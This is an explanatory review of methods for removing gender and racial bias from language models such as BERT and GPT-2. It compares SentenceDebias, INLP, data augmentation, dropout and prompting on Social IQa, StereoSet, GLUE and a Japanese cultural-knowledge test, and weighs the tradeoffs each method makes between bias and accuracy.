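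SentenceDebias edits the model's representations of sentences. The researcher collects sentences containing words such as "he" and "she", makes a swapped copy of each and finds the directions in which the representations vary most. These directions are taken to carry gender. If v is one such direction, with length 1, and h is a sentence's representation, the edited version is

h′ = h − (h · v)v

For example, if h is (2, 1) and the gender direction v is (0.6, 0.8), then h · v is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Subtracting 2v from h gives h′ = (2 − 1.2, 1 − 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6). Since h′ · v is zero, h′ has no component in the gender direction.

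Iterative Nullspace Projection (INLP) uses a linear classifier to find the directions to remove. The researcher trains the classifier to predict from a representation whether the sentence contains male words, female words or neither, then removes the directions it used so that it can no longer tell the classes apart. Other directions may still carry gender, so the researcher trains a new classifier on the edited representations and repeats the process. Meade and colleagues used 80 classifiers for BERT but only 10 for GPT-2, where larger numbers gave unstable results.

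Three of the methods depend on word lists, which may limit their effect on names. The race list that Meade and colleagues used contains words such as "black", "caucasian", "africa" and "europe", but no first names. Removing the direction that separates "africa" from "europe" might not remove the differences the model has learned between names such as Tanisha and Nancy.

### Debiased models on Social IQa

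In the SODAPOP study, An and colleagues applied all four methods to BERT, using code from Meade and colleagues. They applied SentenceDebias and INLP to a model they had already fine-tuned on Social IQa. For dropout and augmentation, they debiased BERT first and then fine-tuned it. The original model's accuracy was 60.5%, and they reported about 60% to 62% for the debiased models.

They then repeated their test of which wrong answers misled the model. The table gives the percentage of names that clustering put in the right group, where chance would give about 56%.

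| Names compared | Original BERT | INLP (race) | SentenceDebias (race) | Dropout | Augmentation (race) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White women's and White men's | 98 | 98 | 98 | 100 | 98 |
| Black women's and Black men's | 58 | 86 | 58 | 68 | 54 |
| White women's and Black women's | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| White men's and Black men's | 84 | 84 | 84 | 88 | 90 |

None of the methods made White and Black names harder to separate. SentenceDebias produced exactly the same percentages as the original model in all 16 comparisons that An and colleagues ran, whether it targeted race or gender. It probably changed very few of the model's answers.

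INLP seems to have made Black women's and men's names much easier to separate. This doesn't necessarily mean that gender bias grew, because a small change in the data can make k-means clustering produce a different pair of clusters.

The results for individual words are similar. For example, the relative difference for "violent" between Black and White women's names was .039 in the original BERT, .041 after INLP, .039 after SentenceDebias and .036 after augmentation.

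Dropout had a larger effect. "Violent" was no longer among the 15 words most associated with Black women's names, so its relative difference was at most .019. But "rude" now misled the model more often with White women's names (−.047), and the difference for "innocent" reversed from .060 to −.029, although the second value is not significant.

Some of these changes may come from differences between runs rather than from dropout. The dropout and augmentation models had their own fine-tuning runs, and ordinary BERT models can also differ from run to run. Testing several ordinary models would have shown how much the words vary without any debiasing.

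An and colleagues also applied SentenceDebias and INLP to BERT before fine-tuning it instead of after. The models still treated the names differently. None of the test names occurs in the Social IQa training questions, so BERT could not have learned anything about those names from fine-tuning, though fine-tuning could still have strengthened associations that similar names share.

Accuracy stayed the same in these experiments, but most of the bias remained, so the results provide little information about whether removing more of it would reduce accuracy.

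### Balancing the names in the training questions

An and Rudinger augmented the fine-tuning data instead. A program identified the names in each Social IQa training question, and more than 99% of the questions contained one or two. The researchers then made copies of the questions with randomly chosen names, balanced across race, gender and the number of tokens in the name. The new training set had roughly 535,000 questions, about 16 times as many as the original.

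BERT was about 60% accurate after one epoch of training on this set, compared with 60.5% for the model trained on the original questions. An and Rudinger call the method "rather ineffective" because, in most comparisons, the model's mistakes still showed which group a name belonged to.

The experiment is close to the test of reassigning names at random. With the names balanced, BERT could hardly have learned from the questions that certain answers go with certain groups, so the remaining differences probably came from pre-training, as An and Rudinger conclude.

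It is less clear whether those differences shrank, because the researchers measured only how accurately they could assign names to groups, and that accuracy can stay near 100% even as the differences shrink.

The training objective may also explain the weak result. Fine-tuning rewards the model for choosing the right answer with every name, but it does not directly penalise choosing one wrong answer for Nichelle and another for Nancy. A penalty for any difference between the model's answers to versions of a question that vary only in the name would address the problem more directly.

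### Language ability after debiasing

Meade and colleagues measured the wider effects of debiasing, and the table shows their results for models debiased for gender. The first two scores come from StereoSet, where the ideal values are 50 for stereotypes and 100 for language modelling. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better. Perplexity values for BERT and GPT-2 are not comparable with each other. The GLUE column gives average scores after fine-tuning.

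| Model | Stereotype score | Language modelling score | Perplexity | GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 60.3 | 84.2 | 4.5 | 77.7 |
| BERT, augmentation | 59.6 | 83.1 | 4.1 | 77.5 |
| BERT, dropout | 60.7 | 83.0 | 4.2 | 76.3 |
| BERT, INLP | 57.3 | 80.6 | 6.2 | 76.8 |
| BERT, SentenceDebias | 59.4 | 84.2 | 4.5 | 77.8 |
| GPT-2 | 62.7 | 91.0 | 30.2 | 73.0 |
| GPT-2, augmentation | 64.0 | 90.4 | 35.3 | 74.2 |
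| GPT-2, dropout | 63.4 | 90.4 | 37.4 | 73.2 |
| GPT-2, INLP | 60.2 | 91.6 | 42.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT-2, SentenceDebias | 56.1 | 87.4 | 65.5 | 72.6 |

SentenceDebias reduced bias the most but also did the most damage to language modelling. It lowered GPT-2's stereotype score by 6.6 points but more than doubled its perplexity. StereoSet's combined score would not reflect this damage. The combined score calculated from these figures rises from 68 to 77, because the language modelling score fell by much less than the stereotype score improved.

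The loss in accuracy varied greatly between models. INLP lowered RoBERTa's stereotype score from 66.3 to 60.8, and its language modelling score fell by only 0.7 points. Augmentation lowered the stereotype score of ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, from 59.9 to 55.9, but its language modelling score dropped from 89.8 to 77.1. Some of ALBERT's apparent improvement may only reflect worse predictions, since a model that chose at random would score 50, the same as an unbiased model.

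A low score can also hide a new bias in the opposite direction. SentenceDebias lowered GPT-2's CrowS-Pairs score for religion from 62.9 to 35.2, which is further from 50. CrowS-Pairs has only 105 items about religion, so the exact figure is uncertain.

Meade and colleagues judged a fifth method, Self-Debias, to be the most reliable. It gives the model a prompt stating that the following text discriminates against people because of their gender, identifies which words the prompt makes more likely, and reduces their probability in normal use. This lowered GPT-2's stereotype score by 1.8 points and its language modelling score by 1.9. The method adjusts only word predictions, so it cannot debias a model that answers Social IQa questions through a scoring layer.

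GLUE scores changed much less than perplexity, falling by at most 1.5 points and sometimes rising. Even the GPT-2 model whose perplexity doubled lost only 0.4 points. Meade and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning lets a model relearn whatever the task requires.

But fine-tuning could also restore stereotypes. Meade and colleagues measured bias before fine-tuning and GLUE performance after it, so their results do not show that any model was both accurate and less biased after fine-tuning. Steed and colleagues give reason to doubt this, because strong debiasing of RoBERTa before fine-tuning left its pattern of occupational bias almost unchanged.

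### Further training compared with prompts

Debiasing may reduce accuracy less if it leaves the model's weights unchanged. Kaneko, Bollegala and Baldwin (2025), in *The Gaps between Fine Tuning and In-context Learning in Bias Evaluation*, tested this on eight small models with 61 to 256 million parameters. They compared two training-based debiasing methods with two that use only the prompt. One prompt is an instruction to give an unbiased answer that does not rely on stereotypes, and the other contains examples that contradict gender stereotypes.

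A fair comparison requires equal reductions in bias, since a method that reduces bias less will naturally reduce accuracy less too. Kaneko and colleagues therefore picked versions of the trained models whose bias scores were within .005 of those achieved by prompting. They then measured performance on reading comprehension, inference between sentences and working out who a pronoun refers to.

Debiasing through training lowered performance more than prompting did, and the differences were statistically significant. Training only small added modules, called adapters, also lowered performance more than prompting did.

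The models' internal states are consistent with this result. Kaneko and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each model's final representations of the same text before and after debiasing. Similarity was .51 to .66 after full training, .59 to .70 with adapters and .73 to .87 with prompts. Prompts therefore seem to change the model less for the same reduction in bias.

They also argue that sentence-preference tests such as StereoSet better predict bias on tasks when models learn from prompts than when they are fully fine-tuned. The correlations were .29 to .44 with prompts and −.02 to .25 after full fine-tuning. But with only eight models, a correlation must reach about .71 to be significant at the 5% level, so even the higher values could be due to chance.

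Updating only part of a model is a compromise between the two approaches. In *Debiasing Pre-Trained Language Models via Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Gira, Zhang and Lee (2022) trained a very small subset of a model's parameters on WinoBias and CrowS-Pairs, according to Zheng, Guerrerio and colleagues (2026) in *When Debiasing Backfires*. A better score on either dataset after such training would be weak evidence of lower bias, because the model has already seen the test material.

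### Effects on other groups

Debiasing for one group may also change how a model treats others. Zheng and colleagues tested this with GPT-2 and TinyBERT, a 14-million-parameter BERT. They edited Wikipedia in three ways: removing sentences that a classifier flagged as stereotypes of one group, removing every sentence that mentioned the group, or swapping references to paired groups. They used the edited text either to pre-train a model from scratch or to continue training an existing one. They then used StereoSet to score the models separately for women, men, Black people, White people, Christians and Muslims.

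Zheng and colleagues emphasise the harmful side effects. For example, when they pre-trained GPT-2 without stereotypes of women, its score for women fell from 56.3 to 55.8, slightly closer to 50, but its score for Muslims rose from 56.0 to 57.6.

Their full results are more mixed. In four experiments, one for each combination of model and training stage, they removed stereotypical sentences from the whole of Wikipedia. The targeted group's score improved, meaning it moved closer to 50, in 23 of 24 cases. Of the 120 scores for the other groups, 65 improved, 46 worsened and 9 stayed the same.

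Many of the shifts may also be due to chance. Zheng and colleagues used a single random seed, and most of the shifts were no more than two or three points. In the experiment by D'Amour and colleagues, changing only the seed changed BERT's combined StereoSet score by more than three points. The comparison for the TinyBERT models pre-trained on all of Wikipedia is also weaker, because the researchers used the publicly released version as the baseline instead of training their own on unedited text.

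Chance would also explain why some effects changed direction. Pre-training TinyBERT on text that never mentioned women lowered its score for Christians from 60.2 to 56.6, while continued training on the same text raised it from 56.5 to 60.1. Zheng and colleagues see this as evidence that side effects are unpredictable. Repeating the training with other random seeds would show whether these effects are real.

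The loss in language ability was small. Removing stereotypical sentences never lowered the language modelling score by more than 1.3 points in the four experiments. Removing every sentence that mentions a group, which also removes a great deal of ordinary information, sometimes lowered the score more. GPT-2 lost 2.5 points without sentences about women and 3.1 without sentences about men, but less than half a point without sentences about any other group.

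One experiment with a larger model, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, gave similar results. Continued training on text without mentions of women lowered the model's stereotype score for women from 70.7 to 66.3. The scores for men, White people and Muslims also fell, while those for Black people and Christians each rose by 1.3 points. The language modelling score dropped from 90.7 to 89.7.

### Stereotypes and cultural knowledge

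General tests may underestimate how much debiasing reduces accuracy, because few of their questions concern the groups involved. *Bias Mitigation or Cultural Commonsense?* (Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier work by Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki found that gender debiasing reduced performance more on questions containing gendered words than on a benchmark as a whole.

Yamamoto and colleagues looked for a similar effect on knowledge of Japanese customs. They wrote 66 pairs of question templates about age, gender and social rank, and varied the wording, names and answer order to produce 11,952 questions. The two items in a pair share a background, question and answer choices, and differ in one sentence.

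In one pair, Sato and Suzuki are a couple, a man and a woman, and the question is which of them is the woman. Japanese family names do not indicate gender. The first version adds that Suzuki was violent towards Sato. This does not show which of them is the woman, so the right answer is "unknown", and choosing Sato reflects a stereotype. The second version adds that Sato celebrated Shichi-go-san at the ages of three and seven. Girls celebrate this festival at those ages and boys at five, so Sato is the woman.

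The bias score is calculated the same way as for ambiguous BBQ questions (stereotyped minus opposite answers), and the score for cultural questions is accuracy. Yamamoto and colleagues also tested the models on JCommonsenseQA, a set of general commonsense questions in Japanese.

The researchers gave ten models a basic prompt and four debiasing prompts, each in three wordings. One debiasing prompt warned the model against biased answers. Another had it list a reason for each choice before answering. A third had it identify the biased choice and explain why it was biased, and the last had it answer, then answer again without stereotypes. For each debiasing prompt, they calculated the percentage change in bias and in accuracy from the basic prompt.

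Across all models and prompts, larger reductions in bias tended to come with larger losses of cultural accuracy (Spearman correlation between the two changes = .610, p = .0001). The worst loss was 75% of the original accuracy, which would take a model from 40% of questions correct to 10%. There was no sign of the same relationship with general commonsense (correlation = .029, p = .433).

The overall correlation is more useful than the correlations for individual models, which are each based on only four prompts. Four values can be ordered in only 24 ways, so even a perfect correlation would have a one-sided p-value of about .04. But the overall p-value is probably too small, because it treats the 40 results as independent when they come from only ten models, several of them closely related.

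The debiasing prompts lowered cultural accuracy without erasing cultural knowledge, since a prompt leaves the model's weights unchanged. They made models choose "unknown" more often on both kinds of question. That answer is always right on the bias questions but right on only about 2% of the cultural ones. A model that always chose it would have a perfect bias score and almost no cultural accuracy, so the test's design makes a tradeoff likely whenever debiasing makes models choose "unknown" more often.

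The models seem to have difficulty telling a stereotype from a legitimate clue. In Swallow, a 70-billion-parameter Japanese model, prompts that lowered the probability of the stereotyped choice also lowered the probability of the correct cultural answer. They did not lower it for correct answers to general commonsense questions.

Changing the model's weights also reduced both bias and cultural accuracy. Yamamoto and colleagues fine-tuned Swallow for three epochs on 7,410 BBQ questions about disability, nationality, appearance and religion, none of which were topics in the Japanese test. The right answer to many BBQ questions is "unknown", so the model may again have learned to be more cautious.

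Before debiasing, the ten models' bias scores and cultural accuracy were only weakly correlated (a Spearman correlation of .19, calculated from the published scores), which suggests that the tradeoff is avoidable. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a reasoning model, had the highest cultural accuracy (66.6%) and a bias score of 13.2%, compared with 38.5% and 29.9% for GPT-4o mini. The reasoning model may have done well on the cultural questions without relying more on stereotypes because some of them take several steps to answer.

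### When accuracy falls

Accuracy falls most when a method removes far more than the stereotype. SentenceDebias damaged GPT-2's general language ability, and augmentation damaged ALBERT's, while INLP reduced RoBERTa's stereotype score by a similar amount with little such damage. The GLUE results suggest that fine-tuning can repair much of the damage, though it risks bringing the bias back.

A method can also lower accuracy by making a model more cautious, if caution is scored as an error. This cannot happen on Social IQa, which has no "unknown" option. Models must choose an answer whatever name appears in the question, and treating names alike should not stop them from choosing the right one.

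The Social IQa experiments have not yet properly tested whether reducing bias lowers accuracy, because no method clearly reduced the bias by much. A better experiment would penalise the model for changing its answer when only the names in a question change, and would increase the penalty in steps. At each step, the researcher would record accuracy and the gap between groups in percentage points, using several seeds. If the gap shrank while accuracy held, that would show the model did not need its associations with the names to answer the questions.
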